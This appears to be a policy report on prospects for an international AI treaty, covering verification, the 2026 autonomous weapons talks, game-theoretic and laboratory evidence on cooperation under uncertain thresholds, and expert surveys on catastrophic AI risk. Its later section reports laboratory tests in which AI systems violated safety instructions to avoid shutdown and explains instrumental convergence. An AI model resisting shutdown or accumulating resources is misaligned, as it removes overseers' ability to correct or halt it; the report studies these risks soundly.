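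### What an AI treaty would have to check

If an AI treaty came to resemble the Montreal Protocol, the main thing to watch would be agreement on the mechanism and size of the harm, whereas agreement on how to detect a violation might matter more for a treaty resembling arms control. Neither the Safety Report's mandate nor the UN Panel's covers how one government could tell that another was breaking a limit on AI, which is the kind of question the Geneva experts were asked in 1958. That question is narrower than the ones the report and the panel assess, and a group could settle it without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe.

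Others have begun to ask for such work. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) describes two appeals from July 2026. Participants in an assembly of Nobel laureates and other experts at the Vatican wanted to prevent AI from improving itself fully automatically "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". Two weeks later, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Clarke calls this request vague, with some justice, but the people who made it presumably think the existing tools are inadequate.

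An AI equivalent of the 1958 report would have to state which activity the treaty limits, the smallest violation that outsiders could detect, and how often they would raise a false alarm. Inspectors would have fewer places to watch than there were seismic zones, because training the largest models takes big data centres that use a great deal of electricity, and most of the known computing power is in two countries. But a developer might hide a training run by splitting it among several smaller sites, roughly as Latter's cavity could muffle a bomb test. Trained models are also files that people can copy. As training methods improve, a limit on computing power would gradually let through the systems it was meant to stop.

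The comparison with arms control is weak because the worst harms that people expect from AI are still forecasts, while nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities before anyone negotiated limits on them. A government can sincerely doubt that the AI harms will happen, but no government in 1972 could doubt what a nuclear missile would do. Agreement on the risk may therefore matter more for an AI treaty than it did for SALT I. The ban on blinding lasers is the nearest precedent for a rule made before the harm occurred, but doctors already knew what a laser does to a retina, and only the use of such lasers by armies was still a forecast.

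The other difference is that companies, not armies, build frontier AI. A treaty would bind states, which would then have to control private firms with valuable secrets. States have done this for chemical weapons. Manufacturers helped work out the inspection rules, and inspectors now visit private factories. But in 2001, after more than six years of talks on biological weapons, the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, partly to protect its biotechnology companies' confidential information. AI laboratories seem closer to those companies than to chemical plants, because their main assets are files and methods.

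A government that fears its own companies will lose control of an AI system gains something from a limit at home even if rivals cheat, but one that fears falling behind gains very little unless it can check what its rivals are doing.

### The autonomous weapons talks of November 2026

Governments are already negotiating about one use of AI in an arms control forum. Since 2014, states have discussed limits on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes it as a framework convention from 1980 with five protocols, each on a category of weapon. One of the protocols bans blinding lasers.

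A Group of Governmental Experts has done most of the work. Despite its name, it consists of government delegations, and it decides by consensus. Since 2023 its task has been to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging the instrument's nature (UN disarmament office, UNODA, 2025). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting for the review conference, according to a United Nations transcript.

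The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes those elements in detail, and what the review conference then did with them, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Under the elements, states should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human command, limit the targets, duration and area of an attack, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. They should guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too much. Responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The ICRC objected that the delegations had only confirmed general principles of existing law and had not agreed on what to prohibit. It wants bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, and argued in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that the conference should open negotiations on a new protocol.

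The conference met in Geneva from 16 November, with several rival plans for the group's next task.

| Plan | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| A proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
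| Adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 a year |

The American delegation argued that states could update a non-binding text more easily and apply it at once. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians. These last points are partly about evidence, so a scientific assessment could in principle address them.

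Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the wording through the last night. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Moscow and Washington, the majority retreated to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions", then to negotiating an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly still rejected the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. both had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold, who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, describes the result as a veto for either power over binding rules.

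The agreed text goes a little further than the old mandate because the group will now draft an instrument, not just a list of elements. The group's 2028 report must also recommend whether states should adopt that instrument as a binding protocol, but any one of the convention's 128 parties can block the recommendation. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Secretary-General Guterres had wanted a legally binding deal by the end of 2026.

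Most states clearly support some kind of rule. On 29 October, in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, 163 states voted for a resolution urging the parties towards negotiations. Five voted against (the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus), and nine abstained, including China. At the conference itself, about 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Reuters in *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

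Neither AI assessment body drove these talks. The talks began nine years before governments commissioned the Safety Report, which covers general-purpose AI, and the General Assembly barred the UN Panel from military subjects. In its statement after the conference, the ICRC cited signs that AI can act beyond the control of its developers and users, a theme of the UN Panel's September brief. But the ICRC has wanted much the same treaty since 2021, so the brief can hardly explain its position.

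The published disputes were not mainly about verification either, although verification would be hard. Software determines whether a drone chooses its own target, so two drones that look identical may differ in that respect.

States that want binding rules could leave the convention and write a treaty without the objectors. They did this with landmines, after a review conference in 1995–96 restricted the weapons but did not ban them. Canada invited willing governments to sign a ban within 14 months, and 122 did. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. Olivia Le Poidevin of Reuters reported in March 2026 that several European countries had recently left the landmine treaty because of threats from Russia. The chair of the expert group told her that some countries might pursue a separate treaty on autonomous weapons if the November conference failed to agree. The expert group meets again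 on 1 March 2027.

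## Why would agreement on a risk make states bind themselves?

A scientific assessment can help bring about a treaty only if somebody uses it. Officials, negotiators and campaigners have used assessments in at least five ways, and each leads to binding rules only under conditions that often do not hold.

### What people do with an assessment

Officials can use an assessment to get a problem onto the agenda. This leads to a treaty if governments had not acted because they had not noticed the problem, and if they are willing to accept the burdens of solving it once they have. An assessment of AI risk can add little in this way, since ministers were worried enough to hold a summit before they commissioned the Safety Report.

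Negotiators can treat an assessment as a common set of facts, which helps when a dispute over facts is holding them up. Such a dispute was part of the problem in the ozone talks, where European officials found it harder to contest the basic science after their own scientists had helped write it up. In Kyoto, delegates had a common account of warming but still disagreed about who should pay.

A government may also learn from an assessment that its own losses will be larger than it thought. The clearest case is from Washington in 1987, when the White House budget office was resisting the strong controls on CFCs that the EPA wanted. According to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), a cost-benefit study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers settled the matter. The economists concluded that the value of preventing future skin cancer deaths far outweighed the cost of controls, whether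 they used industry's estimate of that cost or the EPA's. They could make this comparison only because scientists had already estimated how much ozone CFCs would destroy and how many cancers would follow. For a treaty to result, the losses must be large compared with the cost of avoiding them and must fall on the government's own people, and the treaty must prevent a good part of them.

Agreement on a risk can help states reach binding rules by giving negotiators a number to bargain around. For this to work, scientists must be able to name a dangerous level, and governments must fear crossing it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol aimed to bring atmospheric chlorine back to two parts per billion. Climate negotiators adopted a limit of 2°C in the Copenhagen Accord but then pledged cuts that fell well short of what it required.

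Supporters of a treaty can also quote an assessment at home, but this works only if they have votes or could win them. In 1987 the US Senate voted 80–2 to urge President Reagan to seek deep cuts in CFCs. Ten years later it voted 95–0 against the terms the Kyoto Protocol was likely to have. Sunstein finds no senator who publicly supported ratification, so there was hardly any support in the Senate for the IPCC's findings to strengthen.

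### A game with ten states

Learning about a harm may not change what states do, because each can be better off leaving restraint to the others. Suppose that ten equal states each decide whether to restrain a dangerous activity. A state that does so loses 10 units but reduces the harm to each of the ten, itself included, by 2 units. If all ten restrain the activity, each gains 20 and loses 10, ending up 10 better off than if none had. But a state that does not restrain it while the other nine do gains 18 and loses nothing. Whatever the others do, a state is 8 units better off without restraint, so none of the ten restrains the activity and none gains. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

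Now suppose scientists find that the harm is three times larger than anyone thought, so that each state's restraint is worth 6 to every state. Universal restraint would leave each state 50 better off, so the loss from failing to cooperate is five times as large as people believed. But a state still gets back only 6 of the 10 it spends on restraint, so it still defects. If the harm is six times as large as first thought, a state gets back 12 for the 10 it spends, and it restrains itself even if no other state does.

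| What scientists find | If nine others restrain: restrain / defect | If no others restrain: restrain / defect | What a self-interested state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state's restraint is worth 2 to everybody | 10 / 18 | −8 / 0 | Defects |
| It is worth 6 | 50 / 54 | −4 / 0 | Defects |
| It is worth 12 | 110 / 108 | 2 / 0 | Restrains |
| It is worth 2, and each state loses a further 30 unless all ten restrain | 10 / −12 | −38 / −30 | Restrains if the others do |
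| As above, but the number of states that must restrain could be anything from one to ten | 10 / 15 | −35 / −30 | Defects |

The last two rows add a catastrophe. If every state knows that all ten must hold back to prevent it, a state that defects while the other nine hold back saves 8 and loses 30. Each state therefore does better to hold back as long as it expects the others to do the same. This is a coordination game, and a treaty is most useful here because the states lack only the assurance that the others will hold back.

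In the bottom row nobody knows how many states must restrain themselves to prevent catastrophe, and every number from one to ten is equally likely. One more state's restraint then cuts the chance of catastrophe by only 10 percentage points, which is worth 3 units to that state. With the ordinary benefit of 2, the state gives up 10 and gets back 5, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. All ten defect and lose 30 each, although they could have gained 10 each by cooperating. In this example cooperation survives if the states can narrow the number down to three possibilities, but fails if four remain.

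If the catastrophe were large enough, states would restrain themselves despite the uncertainty. If the loss were 100, a tenth of it would be 10, so each state would expect to gain more from its own restraint than it gave up, as in the third row, and would restrain itself whatever the others did. Better knowledge of the harm therefore changes the outcome either because a state would gain from restraining itself alone, or because it knows the threshold well enough to gain from restraint when the others also restrain themselves.

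The game leaves out that real states differ in size, deal with each other for decades, can pay one another, and can write penalties into a treaty. Suppose members refuse some trade with outsiders, and an outsider loses 2 units for each member that does so. Once five states have joined, a sixth loses 10 by staying out and saves only 8, so it joins. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the Montreal Protocol worked partly in this way. Its parties may not trade in CFCs, or in products containing them, with states that stay out. The parties never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough.

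### A catastrophe threshold in the laboratory

The economist Scott Barrett's theoretical paper *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013) argues that when states know where the threshold for catastrophe is and would lose a great deal by crossing it, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". He and Astrid Dannenberg also tested the idea on people.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played a game in 40 groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions, and another €20 that could be lost but not spent. A player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost about €15. Before buying,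 the players proposed a group target and pledged their own purchases, but neither was binding. The researchers did not tell them that the game was about climate change.

Ten groups played each of four versions. In some versions the threshold was 150 chips, and in others a computerised wheel picked it after the players had paid, with every number from 100 to 200 equally likely.

| Threshold in chips | Loss per player | Groups that avoided the catastrophe | Average chips bought by a group |
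|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, but uncertainty about the threshold led to catastrophe in all 20 groups that faced it. Sixteen of them bought so few chips that catastrophe was certain, and the other four still faced a risk of at least 80%. When the threshold was known, two groups failed, each because a single player gave much less than promised.

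Groups of players facing an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets than groups facing a known one (about 166 chips against 152) but then bought half as many chips. Barrett and Dannenberg saw the same pattern in climate diplomacy, where governments agree on a collective goal but pledge less than it requires.

The two researchers then asked how much uncertainty about the threshold would make cooperation fail. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they kept the average threshold at 150 and varied the range. Their model predicted that cooperation would fail if the range was wider than about 16 chips, which is the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip. Fifty groups played, ten for each range. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those of 2012, so one should not add the two sets of groups together.

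When the threshold lay somewhere between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups made certain of avoiding the catastrophe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. No group avoided it when the range was 140 to 160 or 135 to 165. The share of players who honoured their pledges fell from 98% when the threshold was known to 80% with the narrowest range, 55% with the next, and 18% with the widest.

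### An AI danger whose threshold nobody can name

In these experiments, cooperation was possible when players knew the threshold to within about 3% either way, but failed when they knew it only to within 7%. Nobody can place a threshold for loss of control of AI that precisely, whether in computing power, the length of tasks an agent completes alone, or some other measure. The Safety Report could not specify the point at which an AI system would be dangerous enough to justify mandatory measures. Even if both assessment bodies firmly agreed that a dangerous level exists, states would be in the bottom row of the game.

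*On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that earlier experimenters treated threshold uncertainty as a known set of probabilities, so their players knew that a threshold existed and the odds of where it lay. Governments know neither about AI, which is another way their situation is worse than the players'.

There are also reasons for more optimism. According to *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, a large emitter whose cuts are needed to avoid a catastrophe has reason to make them if it trusts enough others to make theirs. Most of the known computing power for AI is in two countries, so the number of states whose restraint is needed may be very small. An AI catastrophe might also be so much worse than the cost of avoiding it that wide uncertainty would not matter, as with the loss of 100 in the game. The experimenters did not test this, because they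 never varied the average loss. A government would have to believe both that the loss would be that large and that it had a real chance of happening, and experts disagree about the probability of loss of control.

AI risk may also differ from climate change in structure. Each country's greenhouse gas emissions add to a common total, but a single AI system might be enough to cause a loss of control, in which case one defector would undo everyone else's restraint. If the danger level were known, this would make each state's restraint more valuable. While it is unknown, each developer can tell itself that the next model is probably safe, and whoever builds that model first keeps the commercial and military advantage.

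The experiments are good evidence about the incentives but weaker evidence about how often governments would overcome them. The players were students who did not know each other, played one real round for a few euros and could not punish each other, whereas diplomats have years to negotiate and can write enforcement into an agreement. An uncertain warning can still help. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people in experiments cooperate more when facing an uncertain threshold than when there is none. By analogy, agreement that AI has a danger threshold, without agreement on where it lies, might lead to more voluntary effort, but still not enough.

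Governments could set their own limit, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model, but exceeding it would not in itself be disastrous for a state. The treaty would have to penalize violations. For this reason, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend mechanisms like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions when scientists cannot identify a threshold precisely.

### Montreal and Kyoto in dollars

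The American position on ozone was close to the game's simplest case, in which a state gains from restraint even if it acts alone. Sunstein took the EPA's estimates for the Montreal Protocol from an earlier book by Barrett. For Kyoto he used estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that assume industrialised countries could trade emission permits with one another.

| Billions of dollars | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
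|---|---|---|
| US benefits if all parties comply | 3,575 | 12 |
| US benefits if only the United States acts | 1,373 | About 0 |
| US costs | 21 | 325 |
| World benefits | About 1,130 | 96 |
| World costs | 235 | 217 to 338 |

The American figures are in 1985 dollars for Montreal and 1990 dollars for Kyoto. By these estimates, the United States would have gained from acting alone on Montreal even if the EPA had overstated the benefits sixtyfold. Kyoto would have broken even only if Nordhaus and Boyer had understated the American benefits by a factor of about 27.

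Barrett draws the same contrast in his 2008 article, without dollar totals. Ozone loss harms every country and CFC substitutes were cheap, while gradual warming helps some countries and harms others. CFC producers were also best placed to sell the replacements. Barrett calls the starting conditions for ozone "unusually favourable", but he adds that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight and that the treaty's design mattered a great deal. The Montreal Protocol's limits are permanent and apply to rich and poor countries, and a fund pays the poor countries' costs. The Kyoto Protocol's limits lasted five years, and its main penalty for missing a target was a tougher obligation in the next period, which the country could bargain down before agreeing to it.

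The dollar figures deserve some suspicion, because the table shows the United States gaining three times as much from Montreal as the whole world does, which is impossible. The U.S. figure comes from an EPA study that counted more than five million skin cancer deaths up to 2165, while Sunstein based the world figure on a Canadian study that stopped at 2060. The cost of Kyoto was just as uncertain at the time. An early Clinton administration analysis put it at $70 to $110 a year on a family's energy bill, and an industry-funded study put it at $2,700 per household. An IPCC assessment of human influence on the climate could not settle that dispute. In 1998 Barrett himself thought Kyoto's total benefits should exceed its costs if countries made the cuts cheaply, according to *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*.

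Daniel Magraw, a US government official from 1992 to 2001, makes a more basic objection in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008). He calls the estimates for Kyoto so speculative that they are meaningless, and says that from what he saw they did not drive policy. He blames a Congress hostile to regulation, the influence of oil and coal, and a Senate that was refusing to approve environmental treaties generally. His best evidence is the Law of the Sea convention, which the Senate left unratified even though industry, environmental groups and the security establishment all supported it.

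Sunstein thinks a rough sense of high costs and low benefits was enough for senators, and he does not claim that they read the economics. Hostility to regulation cannot fully explain their position, since a conservative administration had embraced the Montreal Protocol. The two explanations may overlap, because a legislator who distrusts regulation will also tend to believe higher estimates of its cost.

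Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, criticize how the benefits of cutting emissions were estimated. They point out that Nordhaus and Boyer turned a small chance of an enormous loss into a modest certain one, and that scientists could not determine what level of greenhouse gases would trigger the enormous loss. They would rather treat emission cuts as insurance. That is reasonable, but Kyoto was a very small policy. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100 and, on their figures, to remove about 2% of the total damage. Even a much more alarming assessment of climate change would have added little to the case for that treaty. A government considering an AI treaty also has to ask how much of the danger it would remove, and neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel's report provides an answer.

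### Networks, interests and trusted assessments

Political scientists have several theories of why science sometimes moves governments, and the two treaties are a small test of them.

Haas's theory, that a network of experts won over the United States and DuPont, fits the Montreal Protocol well. The experts seem to have shared values as well as facts. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* Haas quotes a scientist in an environmental group who called the other side "Martians … with a different standard of values". On climate, the network was far larger and had the IPCC, but it influenced the State Department and not the Senate. Also, no company like DuPont could profit from a quick switch to a substitute. So Haas's theory helps explain how governments came to negotiate in Kyoto, but it explains much less about which of them ended up bound.

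Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta argued in 1994 that a state's position depends on how much the problem would hurt it and how much the remedy would cost. Vulnerable states that can act cheaply push for a treaty, and states with little to lose and high costs stall. This explains why the United States and Britain swapped roles between the ozone and climate treaties. On ozone, the United States expected millions of skin cancers and already restricted CFCs, while Britain earned foreign exchange by exporting them. On climate, Orszag and Dinan reproduce estimates that 2.5°C of warming would cost the United States 0.45% of GDP, Europe 2.83% and China 0.22%, and that Russia would gain.

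India fits the theory less well. It had the largest expected loss of the major emitters, at 4.93%, but refused any limit, although a poor country's high cost of restraint could account for that. Russia ratified a treaty that, under the theory, it should have resisted, because it could meet its target without doing anything. Overall, interests seem to predict the two outcomes better than expert networks do. But the theories are not really rivals, because scientists estimate how vulnerable a state is. In 1970, for example, Americans could not have known that banning CFCs was in their interest.

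The same reasoning suggests that states without frontier AI developers will be the most eager for limits on AI, since they face some of the risk and would give up almost nothing. Their support for an assessment is therefore weak evidence that a treaty will bind the leading AI states.

In *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson ask a narrower question: why do officials use some assessments and ignore others? They conclude that users must find an assessment salient (relevant to a decision they face), credible and legitimate (produced by a process that treated them fairly). The 1986 ozone assessment did well on the first two, since it gave negotiators forecasts for different levels of emissions. It did less well on legitimacy among developing countries, which had little part in it. Most ministers in Geneva endorsed the IPCC's second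 assessment, but governments still set the size of their Kyoto targets by something close to an auction.

The three qualities help explain whether governments take an assessment seriously, but are little help in predicting what they will then give up. They are also easier to identify in hindsight, because people tend to call an assessment salient once somebody has acted on it.

### Waiting for a crisis

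Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests instead that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only after a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore.

The Antarctic ozone hole was the nearest thing to a crisis in the ozone case, and it frightened people although it had not hurt anybody. Peter Morrisette, in Resources magazine around 1990, credits it with rousing world opinion, along with firmer science and the prospect of affordable substitutes. Yet governments had called for a protocol before they heard of the hole. No comparable event preceded the Kyoto Protocol. A drought in North America in 1988 raised interest in global warming, but the first binding limits came nine years later. A treaty evidently does not require a crisis, but the claim about AI concerns only rapid progress, and two treaties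 are not enough to refute it.

An AI disaster could change states' incentives in two ways. It could show a powerful government that its own losses exceed what it would give up through restraint, or it could show everyone roughly where the dangerous level lies. Knowing that level would help negotiators more, but it is more dangerous to learn, since states may find the threshold by crossing it. Barrett and Dannenberg warn that even early signs of a climate tipping point may come too late to act on, and may be false alarms.

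A crisis can also push governments away from binding rules. If people blamed a rival country for an AI disaster, their government might decide to build stronger systems of its own. The outcome probably depends a great deal on what diplomats have already prepared. When news of the ozone hole broke, governments already had a framework convention and were preparing a protocol, so they could agree on binding limits within 28 months.

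## How far do experts disagree about catastrophic AI risk?

When American officials considered limits on ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987, they had an estimate of the harm to set against the cost. AI researchers cannot supply a similar estimate to governments considering limits on AI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Bengio's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 20% and Hinton's as 10–20%. LeCun thinks the chance is effectively zero, according to Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

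People in the field call an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe "p(doom)". Many who give one do not say what period it covers. "Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity losing control of society (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

### What recent surveys measured

Researchers who survey experts can at least control how the questions are worded. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) has the most recent figures from a standing panel of AI experts. The institute puts the same questions to "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. *Survey of AI safety leaders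 on x-risk* (2026) covers people who attended a summit on existential risk. Field asked AI researchers and engineers how far they agreed with nine statements. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues let people who had written AI papers answer in their own words.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, September–November 2025 | 272 experts in 37 countries. Of 826 people invited by email or by colleagues, 20% took part | Divide 100 points among five levels of harm by 2030. The top level is over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar damage to rights or democracy | For dangerous AI capabilities, a mean of 21.5% on the top level, or 12% with cost-effective safeguards | 95% confidence interval for the 21.5% mean: 16.9–26.4% |
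| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | A standing panel of AI experts. The institute's summary gives no sample size or response rate | Will AI cause the deaths of over 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100? | Median 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid | None in the summary |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, February 2026 | 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers. No response rate | "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" | Median 25% | Middle half 14–50%, full range 5–95% |
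| Field, published 2025 | 111 people, about 10% of 1,090 invited | Do you agree that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated? | 43% agreed. Mean 3.13 on a five-point scale | Standard deviation 1.19 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers, a response rate of 7.6% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk | No single worry passed 11% |

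Saeri and colleagues' estimate of 21.5% for 2030 looks about twenty times higher than the institute's, which is 1% even if progress is rapid. Much of the gap comes from the definitions, because the Delphi study counts a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, while the institute's question requires more than 800 million deaths. The institute also asked about a smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15%, much closer to the Delphi result.

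Superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% chance, higher than the experts did, although they tend to give much lower odds of extreme outcomes. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked through the question together. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Saeri and colleagues also found that their experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. So experts agree much more about whether AI will do serious harm than about whether the harm could be almost unlimited.

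The result also depends heavily on who answers. In 2023, before today's AI agents existed, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked 1,321 of them for the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The 2026 summit attendees answered a similar question with a median of 25%. People who go to events on AI risk mostly take the risk seriously already. The audience at one such event at Harvard answered another version of the question before anyone had spoken, and their median fell between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

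Low response rates cause the same problem within each survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, one researcher said she had ignored an invitation to the 2023 survey and suspected that busy senior people generally do the same. Saeri and colleagues think the experts who volunteer may be more worried than the rest, but nobody can check this without hearing from those who didn't respond.

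O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% figure as a corrective to the attention that policymakers give existential risk. The figure is good evidence about what most AI researchers worry about, but weaker evidence about how probable they think a catastrophe is, because somebody who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about fraud. O'Donovan and colleagues also count worries about "alignment and control" separately, at another 4%.

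Past accuracy does not show whom to believe either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters and subject experts on 38 questions from 2022 whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds the two groups about equally accurate. In another group of forecasters, three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. That group's median forecasts for 2025 on tests of AI research skills were mostly right, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. This supports their judgement of how fast AI will advance, but it is little evidence that they are right about what those advances will lead to.

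### The main positions

Bengio and Hinton think that people may lose control of AI. The usual argument is that a system pursuing almost any goal will do better if nobody switches it off and if it has money and computing power, so a capable enough system may resist a shutdown even though nobody trained it to. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. The UN Panel reports laboratory tests in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. These tests are some evidence of such resistance, but the claim that stronger systems would resist outside a test, and succeed, is an extrapolation.

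Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, call AI a "normal technology", a category in which they include major technologies such as electricity. In their view, inventing a capability is much quicker than fitting it into hospitals, courts and factories, where rules and habits change slowly. They therefore expect the effects of AI to spread over decades, giving people time to keep control. They favor policies that make society more resilient over those that restrict who may build AI.

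The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) partly supports this view. On average, its experts put a 35% chance on AI in 2040 being comparable to electricity, and another 35% in total on something bigger, comparable to agriculture or even to the rise of humans. The UN Panel reports that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, which counts against slow diffusion. But asking a chatbot a question is a much smaller change than reorganising a hospital around one, and only the larger kind of change would test Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

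People who dismiss extinction forecasts do so for different reasons. LeCun puts the probability close to zero, while others reject such estimates altogether. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, told Scientific American that he doubts most people who answer these surveys have analysed the risk carefully. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, calls warnings of extinction free advertising for an industry that profits from seeming powerful. Dietterich's doubt is fair, but it applies to a low estimate like 0.12% as much as to a high one like 20%. Salvaggio's point may explain why companies tolerate the warnings, but it doesn't show whether the warnings are true.

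The answers to Field's survey fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool, and tends to think that we can always switch it off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The other sees future AI as an agent that may acquire drives of its own. The first group knew less about AI safety research, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. The evidence for this is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with calling the risks overstated, and people who already fear AI are more likely to read about it. Field also gave respondents short texts, some of them about the dangers of AI, and their views barely changed. One would expect a larger change if ignorance were the main cause.

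### Changes of view in 2026

The institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters in the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, to forecast the size of AI's impact by 2040 on a scale whose top level is 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. Among individuals, 15% raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it. The scale measures importance, so a high forecast does not necessarily mean that the forecaster considers AI dangerous.

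AI systems then improved faster than the panel had expected. Its median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. The same panel put the risk of catastrophe this century five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, so anyone whose low estimate rested on slow progress has a reason to raise it.

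The panel answered the catastrophe questions by 10 June, before the Hugging Face intrusions ended, so its medians cannot reflect them. The most visible change since then has been in what people inside the AI companies say in public. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) treats this as an old view that has reached a new audience, since Hinton and others had given similar odds for years. That seems right, and it suggests that the September statements do not mark a sudden shift in expert opinion.

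### Current systems, future systems and caution

Experts who argue about AI risk may disagree about what current systems do, what that implies about more capable systems, or how much caution is right. The two AI assessments reach agreement mainly about current systems: test scores, known crimes, and what AI agents did in a laboratory or inside Hugging Face. More evidence can settle disputes about current systems, and often does within months.

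Experts agree far less about more capable systems. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought that existing methods could produce AI that does science better than the best scientists. About half expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, while 37% expected future AI to be tools without goals of their own. Individual experts are also unsure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. A government that relied on a single trusted expert would therefore still get a wide range of estimates.

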